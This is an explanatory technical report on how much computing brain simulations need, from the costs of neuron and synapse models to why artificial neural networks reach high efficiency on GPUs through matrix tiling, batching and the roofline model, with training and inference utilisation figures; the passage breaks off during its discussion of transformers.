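# Why artificial neural networks suit GPUs, and what that means for the computing needed to simulate brains

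## What is computed when a brain is simulated, and how is the cost measured?

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates how the electrical activity of a network of nerve cells changes over time. Researchers use these simulations to test ideas about how brain circuits work, and some hope eventually to reproduce whole brains in software. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, take their name and basic unit from nerve cells. Both kinds of program pass signals between simple units through weighted connections and run on the same sorts of computer, but their efficiency differs greatly because of what each calculates. Artificial networks can run near the peak speed of modern chips, while the largest brain simulations appear to reach only one or two percent of their machines' peak arithmetic speed.

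### Neurons, spikes and layers

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) summarises the standard picture, in which a neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and a long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms inside and outside unequal, which produces a voltage across the membrane. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the voltage briefly jumps in an all-or-nothing pulse called a spike.

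The spike travels along the axon to its endings, which meet other cells at junctions called synapses. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the receiving cell. The expected size of this voltage change is called the synapse's weight, and the effect of one spike arriving through one synapse is called a synaptic event. Brains also use direct electrical contacts, slower chemical signals that spread between cells, and possibly signals from non-neuronal cells, but most large simulations leave these out.

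An artificial neuron keeps the weights and drops the spikes. It multiplies each of its input numbers x by a weight w, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A common choice of f replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A layer is a set of such neurons that take the same inputs, each with its own weights. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs has a million weights and needs about two million arithmetic operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. Some researchers liken each input number to a spike rate, which summarizes all the spikes a cell fires over some interval. A basic layer has no voltage that persists from one moment to the next.

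This work is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. For neuron models, researchers commonly count the FLOP needed to simulate one neuron for one millisecond of simulated time. A model that uses 1,000 FLOP per simulated millisecond needs a million FLOP/s to simulate a neuron in real time, and proportionally less if it can run slower.

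### The ladder of neuron models

The cheapest spiking model in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It is a point neuron, which means that it has no spatial extent and a single voltage u stands for the whole cell. The derivation in Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a textbook chapter, treats the membrane as a capacitor, which stores charge, alongside a resistor, through which charge leaks away. An incoming current I divides between the two:

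I = (u − u_rest)/R + C·du/dt

Here u_rest is the voltage at rest, R the resistance and C the capacitance. Multiplying by R, and writing τ for the product RC, gives the standard form:

τ·du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I

Input current moves the voltage u away from rest, and without input the voltage decays back with a time constant τ of about 10 milliseconds. The equation leaves out the spike itself, which lasts about one millisecond. When u reaches the threshold, the program records a spike and resets u to a lower value. The spike's shape can be left out because all of a neuron's spikes have roughly the same shape, so the shape cannot carry information.

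A digital computer advances such an equation in small jumps, the time steps. The simplest method assumes that the rate of change stays constant during a step of length Δt:

u_new = u + (Δt/τ) × [−(u − u_rest) + R·I]

For example, a neuron might have a resting voltage of −65 millivolts, a threshold of −50, a present voltage of −60 and an input R·I of 20 millivolts. With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds and a τ of 10, the factor Δt/τ is 0.01. The bracket comes to −5 + 20 = 15, so the voltage rises by 0.15 to −59.85 millivolts. This is still below the threshold, so the neuron does not fire. If the input stays constant, the neuron fires after about 110 such steps, or 11 milliseconds.

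If the programmer combines the constants in advance, each step takes four operations and a comparison with the threshold. *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) gives this count for a step of one millisecond. Ten steps of 0.1 milliseconds would take 40 operations and ten comparisons. The survey *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) also gives the range of 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond.

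The integrate-and-fire neuron takes little computation to simulate, but it is less realistic than more complex models. Izhikevich compared models by how many of 20 firing patterns of real neurons they could produce, and found that the integrate-and-fire neuron cannot fire in bursts, vary its threshold or respond to the end of an inhibitory input with a spike. He advised that it "should be avoided by all means" unless the aim is mathematical analysis, but modellers still commonly use it in large network simulations.

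The Hodgkin–Huxley model, published in 1952, calculates the spike instead of inserting it by rule. It has one equation for the voltage and three for the state of the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane. The channel equations contain exponentials, which take many operations to compute. Assuming that an exponential takes only ten operations, Izhikevich counted 120 FLOP per 0.1 milliseconds, or 1,200 per millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range from a few hundred to well over a thousand.

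Izhikevich proposed a compromise with two variables, which he found could produce all 20 patterns, using different parameter settings, for 13 FLOP per millisecond. That figure depends on a coarse time step. Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, worked out how short the steps must be for accurate solutions during regular firing. They concluded that Izhikevich's model then needs about as much computation as Hodgkin–Huxley, and that integrate-and-fire still needs the least. Yet Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020), in *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation*, list among the field's widely accepted statements that the Izhikevich model is as efficient as integrate-and-fire. An operation count for a neuron model therefore means little without the time step and accuracy.

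A multi-compartment model represents the neuron's shape. The modeller divides the dendrites and axon into segments, each with its own voltage and often its own channels, and current flows between neighbouring segments. The model can then represent events confined to one branch, such as a local spike in a dendrite. The computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of segments. If each Hodgkin–Huxley compartment takes 1,200 FLOP per millisecond of simulated time, five take 6,000 and a thousand take 1.2 million. Two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes, but some models use thousands.

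Molecular dynamics, at the most detailed end of the range, follows individual atoms. Its simulations usually cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, and at most a few microseconds, but an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues think the method cannot simulate even a single neuron for a useful length of time. It will probably be used to supply measurements for the simpler models.

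Nobody knows how much detail a brain simulation needs. Carlsmith interviewed more than 30 experts and found that much of their disagreement came from different starting assumptions. Some started from simple models that had worked and asked for evidence that more detail was necessary. Others started from the full complexity of the cell and wanted proof that it could safely be simplified.

### Synapses

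An axon branches and can reach thousands of places on other cells. An average neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses. Senk (2026) describes a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface, with on the order of 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses, or about 10,000 per neuron. Small differences in how a program treats each synapse therefore have a large effect on the total computing required.

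In the simplest models, a synapse is a fixed weight. When a spike arrives, the program adds the weight to the receiving neuron's voltage or current, which takes one operation. Real synapses act more gradually, so many models let the effect rise and decay over milliseconds. A current-based synapse injects a set current, while a conductance-based synapse changes how easily ions cross the membrane. Conductance-based synapses take more computing because their effect also depends on the neuron's voltage at that moment.

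Weights can also change. In the Tsodyks–Markram model, each synapse has a store of resources that spikes use up and that refills over time, so the effect of each spike weakens during a rapid series. Changes that last for hours or days underlie learning. A common rule for these changes, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. To apply this rule, the program must record recent spikes from both neurons. Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 FLOP for each synaptic event, not counting learning. The upper figure leaves some margin above a published estimate of 40 FLOP for the gradual time course.

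How often the program does this work matters even more than how much it does each time. In time-driven updating, the program updates every synapse at every step. If each update takes one operation and each step lasts 0.1 milliseconds, a neuron with 10,000 synapses requires 100,000 FLOP per simulated millisecond, 2,500 times the 40 required for its voltage. In event-driven updating, the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. At Carlsmith's estimate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the same 10,000 synapses receive at most ten spikes per millisecond, which require 10 FLOP at the low allowance and 1,000 at the high one. Many simulators combine the two methods, updating neurons at fixed steps and synapses when spikes arrive. This avoids a great deal of arithmetic, but makes the timing of the synaptic updates unpredictable.

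### Four resources

Besides arithmetic, a simulation needs enough memory capacity to hold the state of every neuron and synapse, and enough memory bandwidth, which is the number of bytes per second that can move between a chip's main memory and its arithmetic units. If the model doesn't fit on one chip, it also needs enough communication between chips. Carlsmith assumes in his estimates that everything except arithmetic is in adequate supply, so, as he points out, they cannot show which actual computers would suffice.

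*Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models* (Cremonesi and Schürmann, 2020) counts several of these demands together. It calculates what one neuron needs for one simulated second in each of three published models, with synaptic events arriving at 1 Hz and no long-term learning.

| Model | FLOP | Data moved | Memory occupied |
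|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire point neuron, current-based synapses | 230,000 | 1 MB | 270 KB |
| Point neuron, conductance-based synapses | 17 million | 130 MB | 10 KB |
| Detailed multi-compartment neuron, conductance-based synapses | 8.5 billion | 31 GB | 2.9 MB |

The first two rows both describe point-neuron models, but the second needs about 74 times as much arithmetic. Much of the difference comes from the synapses, whose states the program must update at every time step. The second model uses so little memory because its designers lumped many synapses together. One model can therefore need more arithmetic but less memory than another, which you can't see from a single FLOP figure.

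In all three models, the computer moves between four and eight bytes per operation. A decimal number usually takes up four or eight bytes, so the processor does on the order of one operation for every number it moves. If the data had to come from main memory at every step, all three models would use up the memory bandwidth of the 18-core processor that Cremonesi and Schürmann analysed before all its cores were busy. Adding arithmetic units to such a chip would then not make the simulation faster.

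Memory can limit a simulation even when the hardware can do enough arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. In 2025, a single top-end graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most artificial neural networks, could do that much arithmetic but had only 288 gigabytes of memory.

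Dividing the model among several chips solves the storage problem, but spikes must then reach target neurons on other chips in time to take effect. The time this communication takes depends on bandwidth, the number of bytes a link carries per second, and latency, the delay before the first byte of even a short message arrives. Spike messages are short, and the chips must exchange them repeatedly. In Cremonesi and Schürmann's analysis, latency always became the main obstacle once a simulation was spread over enough processors, and link bandwidth never did.

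### Three targets

The amount of computing needed also depends on what the program has to achieve. One possible aim is to perform the tasks a human brain can perform, by whatever method. Carlsmith calls a program that does this a task-functional model. A count based on the brain's own mechanisms can show that some amount of computing is enough for such a model, but a different method might need far less. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many would be enough for a new one but not the minimum needed.

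Reproducing a brain's outputs is a stricter aim than matching its abilities. A program that solves mathematical problems as well as a certain person matches that person's ability, but to reproduce the person's outputs it would have to give the same answers, including the same mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues use "simulation" only for a model that produces the same outputs as its target from the same inputs and starting conditions, whether or not it works in the same way inside.

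They use "emulation" for a model that also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at a chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary does not mention, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the trace of the memory itself, or would report that there was none. Published figures for the computing needed to emulate a human brain range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail.

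Most neuroscientists are less strict and call any program that computes the activity of model neurons a simulation. The rest of this report uses the word in that broad sense, except where the distinction matters.

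## Why do artificial neural networks run so efficiently on GPUs?

GPUs can do arithmetic far faster than they can fetch numbers from memory, so they suit programs that do many operations for each byte they move. A large layer of artificial neurons can do hundreds of operations per byte, as long as it processes many inputs together. By contrast, the neuron models that Cremonesi and Schürmann analysed move four to eight bytes for every arithmetic operation.

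### The parts of a GPU

A GPU contains many small processors, called streaming multiprocessors, which share a main memory. The NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU and the standard example from here on, has 132 multiprocessors, each with 128 ordinary arithmetic units in four groups of 32. The units in a group normally carry out the same instruction at the same time, each on its own data item. They can also take different paths through a program, which is usually called warp divergence (*How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling*, 2026). The group then works through the paths one after another, and the units not on the current path do nothing.

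Each multiprocessor also has four tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices and add up the results. Multiplying two 4 × 4 blocks takes 64 multiply-and-add steps but only 32 input numbers. According to NVIDIA's data sheet, the H100's ordinary units reach 67 trillion FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, and its tensor cores reach about 15 times as much on 16-bit numbers. Operations that do not fit into matrix blocks run on the ordinary units, as NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* explains. A program without matrix multiplications therefore cannot use most of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

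The 80-gigabyte main memory is outside the processor chip, which has much faster but much smaller storage of its own. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) lists the amounts for one version of the H100: a 60-megabyte cache shared by all multiprocessors, and in each multiprocessor up to 228 kilobytes of working memory and 256 kilobytes of registers, from which the arithmetic units take their numbers. All of this on-chip storage adds up to well under one percent of the main memory.

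Fetching a number from main memory takes much longer than multiplying it, so a GPU switches to other work while it waits. Each multiprocessor of the H100 can hold 2,048 threads, which are parallel strands of a program, and when one group of threads is waiting for data, the multiprocessor runs another. The whole chip can hold about 270,000 threads, so a program needs a great many independent pieces of work to keep it busy. In an extreme example from NVIDIA, a single thread that does 16,000 operations on 16 bytes hardly uses the memory but leaves nearly the whole chip idle.

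### Cutting a matrix multiplication into tiles

The weights of a layer form a matrix W, with one row for each neuron and one column for each number in the input. If the program processes several inputs together, as a batch, it places them as the columns of a second matrix, X. The product Y = WX contains every neuron's weighted sum for every input. For M neurons and N inputs of K numbers each, computing Y takes M × N × K multiply-and-add steps, or 2MNK FLOP. The program uses each weight in N of these steps, one per input, and each input number in M steps, one per neuron.

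A careless program would waste this opportunity. If it calculated every entry of Y separately, it would fetch one weight and one input number for each multiply-and-add. With 16-bit numbers, which occupy two bytes each, that makes four bytes for two operations, or 0.5 FLOP per byte. GPU programs avoid this by dividing the output into rectangular tiles. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* describes the procedure, which runs as follows:

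1. The program assigns each tile of Y to a block of threads on one multiprocessor.
2. The block copies a narrow strip of the weights it needs, and the matching strip of the inputs, into on-chip memory.
3. The tensor cores multiply the two strips and add the products to running totals, which stay on the chip.
4. The block repeats this with the next pair of strips until it has covered the full length K, and then writes the finished tile to main memory.

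For a tile with 128 rows and 128 columns, the block loads 128 weights and 128 input numbers at each step along K, a total of 512 bytes if each number has 16 bits. The tensor cores multiply every weight by every input number and add the results to running totals. These 128 × 128 multiply-and-add steps are 32,768 FLOP, or 64 FLOP per byte, compared with 0.5 for the careless program. In general, a tile with a rows and b columns of 16-bit numbers gives ab/(a + b) FLOP per byte. The most efficient tiles in NVIDIA's library measure 256 × 128, which gives 85 FLOP per byte. The shared cache raises the figure further, because blocks working on tiles in the same row need the same weights, and only the first request has to go to main memory.

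Bigger tiles allow more reuse, but they leave fewer pieces of work to spread over the chip. NVIDIA gives the example of the A100, the H100's predecessor, which has 108 multiprocessors. A multiplication that divides into exactly 108 tiles fills the chip. Adding eight columns to the output raises the count to 117 tiles, and the last nine must run in a second round, which leaves 99 multiprocessors idle and roughly doubles the time. Developers know the sizes of a network's layers before it runs, so they can usually avoid such cases.

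### The roofline rule

Whether memory or arithmetic limits a program depends on how much of each it needs. Let F be the number of operations and D the number of bytes that the program moves to or from main memory. If the chip can do P operations and move B bytes per second, then

time for arithmetic = F/P

time for memory = D/B

A GPU can fetch the next strips while its tensor cores multiply the present ones. If the two kinds of work overlap completely, the program takes as long as the slower of them. Its speed in FLOP/s is F divided by that time:

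attainable FLOP/s = F ÷ max(F/P, D/B) = min(P, F/D × B)

The ratio F/D is the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte. The attainable speed is therefore the lower of the peak speed and the arithmetic intensity times the bandwidth. Plotted against intensity, it rises in a straight line and then stays flat at the peak, which is why engineers call this the roofline model. The line bends at an intensity of P/B, which ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), slides from a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory, calls "machine balance". If arithmetic and memory traffic did not overlap at all, the program would take at most twice as long as the formula predicts.

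NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 gives a speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes that half the weights are zeros in a fixed pattern, which lets the chip skip them, but most networks do not have this pattern. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives half that speed for ordinary dense matrices, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Since the H100's memory bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes per second, it must do about 300 FLOP for each byte it moves to or from memory to stay fully busy. Another version of the chip, with slower arithmetic and faster memory, needs 214.

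The A100 needed about 150 operations per byte. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the H100 improved arithmetic more than bandwidth, though it improved both. NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU has 19.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth and a dense 16-bit peak of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which brings the ratio back down to about 208. The ratio is much higher for the shorter number formats that many AI developers now use, at 911 with 8-bit numbers and about 1,820 with 4-bit numbers.

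### One layer, one input or many

Consider a layer with 8,192 neurons and 8,192 input numbers, a size that NVIDIA uses in its guide. It has 67 million weights, which occupy 134 megabytes in 16-bit numbers and do not fit in the H100's on-chip memory. The GPU has to read them all from main memory each time it runs the layer, however many inputs it processes. For n inputs, the arithmetic intensity is

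8,192² × n / (8,192² + 2 × 8,192 × n)

The second term in the denominator represents the inputs and outputs. When n is small, this term hardly matters, and the intensity is almost equal to n. The following table applies the roofline rule to the H100.

| Inputs processed together | FLOP per byte | Time for memory | Time for arithmetic | Attainable share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 µs | 0.13 µs | 0.3% |
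| 32 | 32 | 40 µs | 4 µs | 11% |
| 128 | 124 | 41 µs | 17 µs | 42% |
| 512 | 455 | 45 µs | 69 µs | 100% |
| 8,192 | 2,731 | 120 µs | 1,100 µs | 100% |

With one input, the tensor cores need only about 1/300 as much time as the memory. A batch of 128 inputs takes only about one microsecond longer than a single input. Arithmetic becomes the limit at around 320 inputs, and beyond that the time grows in proportion to batch size. These are ideal figures, and How To Scale Your Model says an H100 can usually reach only 80 to 85% of its stated peak.

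Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token counts as one input to a layer. The layer applies the same weights to every token, whether the tokens come from one text or many. A training run with two million tokens per batch on 128 GPUs gives each GPU about 16,000 tokens, far more than it needs to run efficiently.

Batching helps only because all the inputs share the same weights. *How To Scale Your Model* includes an exercise in which each input has its own weight matrix. The arithmetic stays the same, but the GPU must read a new matrix for each input. With 8-bit numbers, the arithmetic intensity is about two FLOP per byte, whatever the batch size.

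Shorter number formats raise the number of inputs needed at a time by less than they raise the machine ratios, because each weight also takes up fewer bytes. Processing one input takes about two FLOP per byte of 8-bit weights and four per byte of 4-bit weights. A Rubin GPU therefore needs about 210 inputs at a time with 16-bit numbers and about 460 with either of the shorter formats.

### Regularity and reuse

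The layer has two properties that are easily confused, regularity and reuse. Regularity means that the program's steps and memory addresses are known in advance and are the same for many data items, which lets the program use the full bandwidth of the memory. Reuse is the number of operations the program performs on each number it fetches, and high reuse lets it use the full speed of the arithmetic units.

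Regularity helps the program use memory bandwidth well. It reads the weights in the order they are stored, so it can request each strip before the tensor cores need it. It can also split the work evenly among the multiprocessors. A program that reads from scattered addresses loses bandwidth because memory delivers data in blocks of neighbouring bytes. If the program needs only one four-byte number from each 32-byte block, it wastes seven-eighths of the bandwidth. For a program that does one operation per useful byte, this lowers the attainable share of the H100's peak from 0.3% to about 0.04%.

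A network that runs on a single input does regular computations but reuses little of the data it loads. It can use all the memory bandwidth while the tensor cores wait for data. The same is true of many small steps between the matrix multiplications, even in a large batch. Replacing negative numbers with zero takes one operation for each number the GPU reads and writes back, or 0.25 FLOP per byte with 16-bit numbers. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's numbers to a standard range, stays below 10 FLOP per byte in NVIDIA's estimates. Programmers often merge such steps with the ones before or after them so that the intermediate results never leave the chip.

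### Other properties that help

Some networks reuse weights many times even on a single input. A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, applies a small set of weights called a filter at every position in an image. If the image has 100 × 100 positions, each weight is used in about 10,000 multiplications. Programs can arrange this work as a matrix multiplication in which the positions serve as the batch.

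Neural networks also tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so they can use shorter numbers, which GPUs process faster. Halving the length of the numbers lets the memory deliver twice as many per second, and going from 16 to 8 bits also doubles the peak speed of the H100's tensor cores. The newer Rubin GPU can do 33 trillion FLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, 130 trillion on 32-bit numbers and 35,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, so a program that needs 64 bits runs at about a thousandth of the top speed. AI developers keep long numbers for the few steps that are sensitive to rounding. The company Reflection, for example, trained its Beam language model mostly with 16-bit numbers but kept a 32-bit master copy of the weights, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

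An ordinary network contains no branches that depend on the data, so every input passes through the same layers in the same order. Even replacing negative numbers with zero needs no branch, because the GPU can apply one instruction, "take the larger of x and 0", to all the numbers. The fixed order also simplifies the work of the host, the conventional processor that sends the GPU its commands. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report by NVIDIA, describes how a program can record a sequence of these commands once and replay it at every step. The recording works only if no matrix changes size.

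When a model is spread over many GPUs, the chips must exchange intermediate results or corrections to the weights. They do so at fixed points, so programmers can schedule the transfers in advance and run them during other work. Reflection sent the data in fixed-size portions while the chips were calculating. At first, one normalisation routine occupied so many multiprocessors that the transfers stalled, and replacing it shortened each training step by 10%.

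The roofline rule also applies to the links between chips. In an example from How To Scale Your Model, two chips each do half of every sum in a layer and then exchange their partial results. At the speeds assumed there, the arithmetic takes longer than the exchange only if the layer has more than about 8,800 input numbers. Batch size doesn't change this threshold, because a larger batch increases the arithmetic and the traffic in the same proportion. Large layers are therefore easier to divide efficiently among chips than small ones.

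### How much of the peak do training runs use?

AI developers usually measure efficiency as model FLOPs utilisation. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as

utilisation = tokens per second × FLOP needed per token ÷ peak FLOP/s

Training takes roughly six FLOP per weight for each token, two to calculate the network's output and four to work out how the weights should change. The measure counts only the arithmetic the model requires, and leaves out any that the program repeats to save memory. It differs from the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software displays, which can remain high while the tensor cores wait for data.

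The highest figures come from dense models, in which every token uses every weight. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an average of 558 trillion FLOP/s per GPU on 128 H100s, or 56% of the peak. Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 (2024) reached 38 to 43% on H100 clusters, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026).

Most of the largest recent models are mixtures of experts, in which some layers consist of many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. This saves much arithmetic but reduces reuse and regularity. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so each expert receives on average one token in 32. To give every expert 300 tokens, a batch must contain almost 10,000. It is also impossible to know beforehand which tokens each expert will receive, or how many.

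NVIDIA found that matrix multiplications took up about 70% of the running time in the dense version of Llama 3 with 405 billion weights, but less than half in DeepSeek-V3. Sorting tokens and sending them to the right experts added about 9% to the time for a layer even after optimisation, and without optimisation the traffic between GPUs could take up to 60% of total training time. With these problems largely solved, NVIDIA's software trained Qwen3-235B at 320 trillion FLOP/s per H100, about 32% of the 16-bit peak. That test forced the router to spread tokens evenly across the experts, which real training does not guarantee.

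Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of uneven routing in *BaGuaLu-2*. They trained a model with 423 billion weights on 512 GPUs, and the load was fairly even in 97.1% of training steps. In the remaining 2.9%, the busiest experts received up to 2.6 times their share of the tokens. When the program set aside only enough memory for normal steps, it reached 30% utilisation but crashed at these peaks, and each restart took as long as 16 steps. Setting aside memory for the worst case prevented the crashes but lowered utilisation to 24.6%. Their system instead adjusts its memory use at every step. On 12,288 GPUs with a peak of 480 trillion FLOP/s each, it sustained 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which they report as 35% utilisation.

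Other recent runs have had lower utilisation. Reflection trained Beam, also a mixture of experts, on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs. Utilisation was 21% when the run was going smoothly, but averaged 18% because the system needed time to regain full speed after each restart. The run recovered from failures 103 times in 22 days. Steps that counted towards the final model filled only 77% of that time, so the run used about 14% of the chips' arithmetic capacity. In later training on longer texts, utilisation fell to 13.7% and then 7.7%. These two figures probably understate the work, since Reflection's count omits the arithmetic for comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text.

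*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a run on up to 512 GPUs with an average of 21% and a peak of 31%. In a later stage the average was about 8%, which the report attributes to data-dependent processing and masking steps. That stage also used fewer GPUs, so the two averages are not directly comparable, but the explanation fits what NVIDIA and Zhai and colleagues found.

These percentages depend on which peak speed the developers divide by. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the speed of 4-bit training by the GPU's 16-bit peak, and notes that the result can exceed 100%. Large training runs in 2025 and 2026 mostly reached between a fifth and a little over half of their machines' peak for the number format they used, while they were running normally.

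### Generating text for one user

A language model answers a question in two stages. First, it processes the question, or prompt. The prompt's tokens are all available at once, so they form a batch, and the GPU can come close to its peak. The model then generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so with a single user the GPU has only one input to process at each step. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the arithmetic intensity of this second stage at one to two FLOP per byte.

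Cohere (2026), an AI company, gives figures for its model North Mini Code on one H100. The model has 30 billion weights and uses 3.3 billion of them for each token. To generate each token, the GPU must read 6.6 gigabytes of weights and about 0.5 gigabytes of stored results from earlier in the conversation. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the GPU to about 470 tokens per second. Even at that limit, the GPU would use only 0.3% of its peak FLOP/s, as in the example of the single layer. With the widely used program vLLM, the GPU generates 185 tokens per second, which is 39% of the bandwidth limit and about 0.12% of peak FLOP/s.

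A program can therefore be regular and still use a very low share of peak FLOP/s. Text generation reads memory in an almost completely predictable order, but it reuses too little of the data it reads. Regularity makes full bandwidth possible but doesn't guarantee it, as the gap between 185 and 470 tokens shows. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025), in *Look Ma, No Bubbles!*, found that two popular programs used at most half of an H100's bandwidth when generating a single text with a small model. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models with seven to eight billion weights and found that an H100 reached only 27% of its bandwidth, while NVIDIA's L4, a smaller GPU with less than a tenth of the bandwidth, reached 81% of its own.

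Part of the reason is that generating a token involves many short operations, and starting each one takes some time. The faster the memory, the larger the share of total time these pauses take up. *RPU* (2026) also cites the delay before data arrive from memory, which the GPU cannot hide when it has so little arithmetic to do in the meantime. In its measurements, an H100 drew 90% of its rated power while processing a prompt and 34% while generating text. Yet each arithmetic operation took 10 to 1,000 times as much energy in small-batch generation as in large matrix multiplications, because the energy for moving a weight was spread over so few operations.

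Companies can generate text for many users at once, so that each weight the GPU reads is used in several conversations. Memory capacity limits the number of conversations. The weights of Cohere's model occupy about 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes. If each conversation takes half a gigabyte, the remaining 20 or so gigabytes can hold about 40, far fewer than the roughly 300 inputs needed to keep the tensor cores busy. Each token also uses only about a ninth of the weights, so the conversations would not share all the weights that the GPU reads. Spreading the model over several GPUs leaves more room for conversations, but the chips must then exchange data for every token.

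## Did neural networks become regular because the hardware rewarded it?

Large, dense layers suit GPUs very well. Researchers may have settled on these layers because they work best, in which case it was lucky that a suitable chip existed. Or researchers may have settled on them because GPUs ran the alternatives too slowly.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than their rivals. She calls this the hardware lottery. An early loser was Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not make the parts precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered his ideas about a century later, when they had the electronics to carry them out.

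Hooker's main example is deep neural networks. By 1989 researchers had convolutional networks and backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight should change. The field took decades to see deep networks as promising, and Hooker attributes much of the delay to hardware. The processors of the time handled instructions largely one after another and ran out of memory bandwidth on matrix multiplications. Most AI researchers worked instead on systems of logical rules, which suited the programming languages LISP and Prolog. Then a few groups tried GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for graphics. In 2012 Google used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

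Hooker expects specialised chips to make unusual ideas even harder to pursue. Her example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on conventional processors but very slowly on GPUs. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so companies design chips for networks that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that transformers, the design behind most language models, might also crowd out better methods that lack efficient hardware.

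Hooker concedes that her argument is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. The record of particular designs still gives some evidence.

### Convolutional networks in 2012

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network that won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Until then, such networks had needed too much computation to be used on large sets of high-resolution images. This one had 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two GPUs.

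The hardware also led to a design choice that image recognition didn't require. Each GPU had only three gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split the neurons evenly between two GPUs and let the halves exchange signals only at certain layers. In three of the five convolutional layers, a neuron received input only from neurons on its own GPU.

Convolution has advantages on any chip. An edge or a texture can appear anywhere in an image, and neighbouring pixels are more closely related than distant ones. A convolutional layer builds in both assumptions, so it needs far fewer weights than an ordinary layer. The network also needed more than a million labelled images, and collections of that size had only recently become available. Researchers designed convolutional networks in the 1980s, long before anyone ran them on GPUs. GPUs can therefore explain why this design overtook its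 rivals when it did, but not why it is regular.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

For language, the leading design before 2017 was the recurrent network. It reads a text one token at a time and keeps a summary h, which it updates with each new token x:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Each update can begin only after the previous one has finished. During training, a program can process several texts at once, but memory limits how many.

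Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, replaced this chain with the transformer. For each token, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to average the values. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, the calculation is

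Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a key and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so two matrix multiplications cover every position at once.

Vaswani and colleagues chose attention layers over recurrent ones partly because they run faster on parallel hardware. For a text of n tokens, a recurrent layer needs n steps in sequence, while an attention layer needs a fixed number. The attention layer does more arithmetic on long texts, because its operations grow with n²w, where the width w is the count of numbers per token, while a recurrent layer's grow with nw². At 8,192 tokens and a width of 512, the attention layer does about 16 times as many operations. They also chose to compare queries with keys by multiplication, rather than by a method of similar theoretical complexity, because optimised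 matrix code made multiplication much faster.

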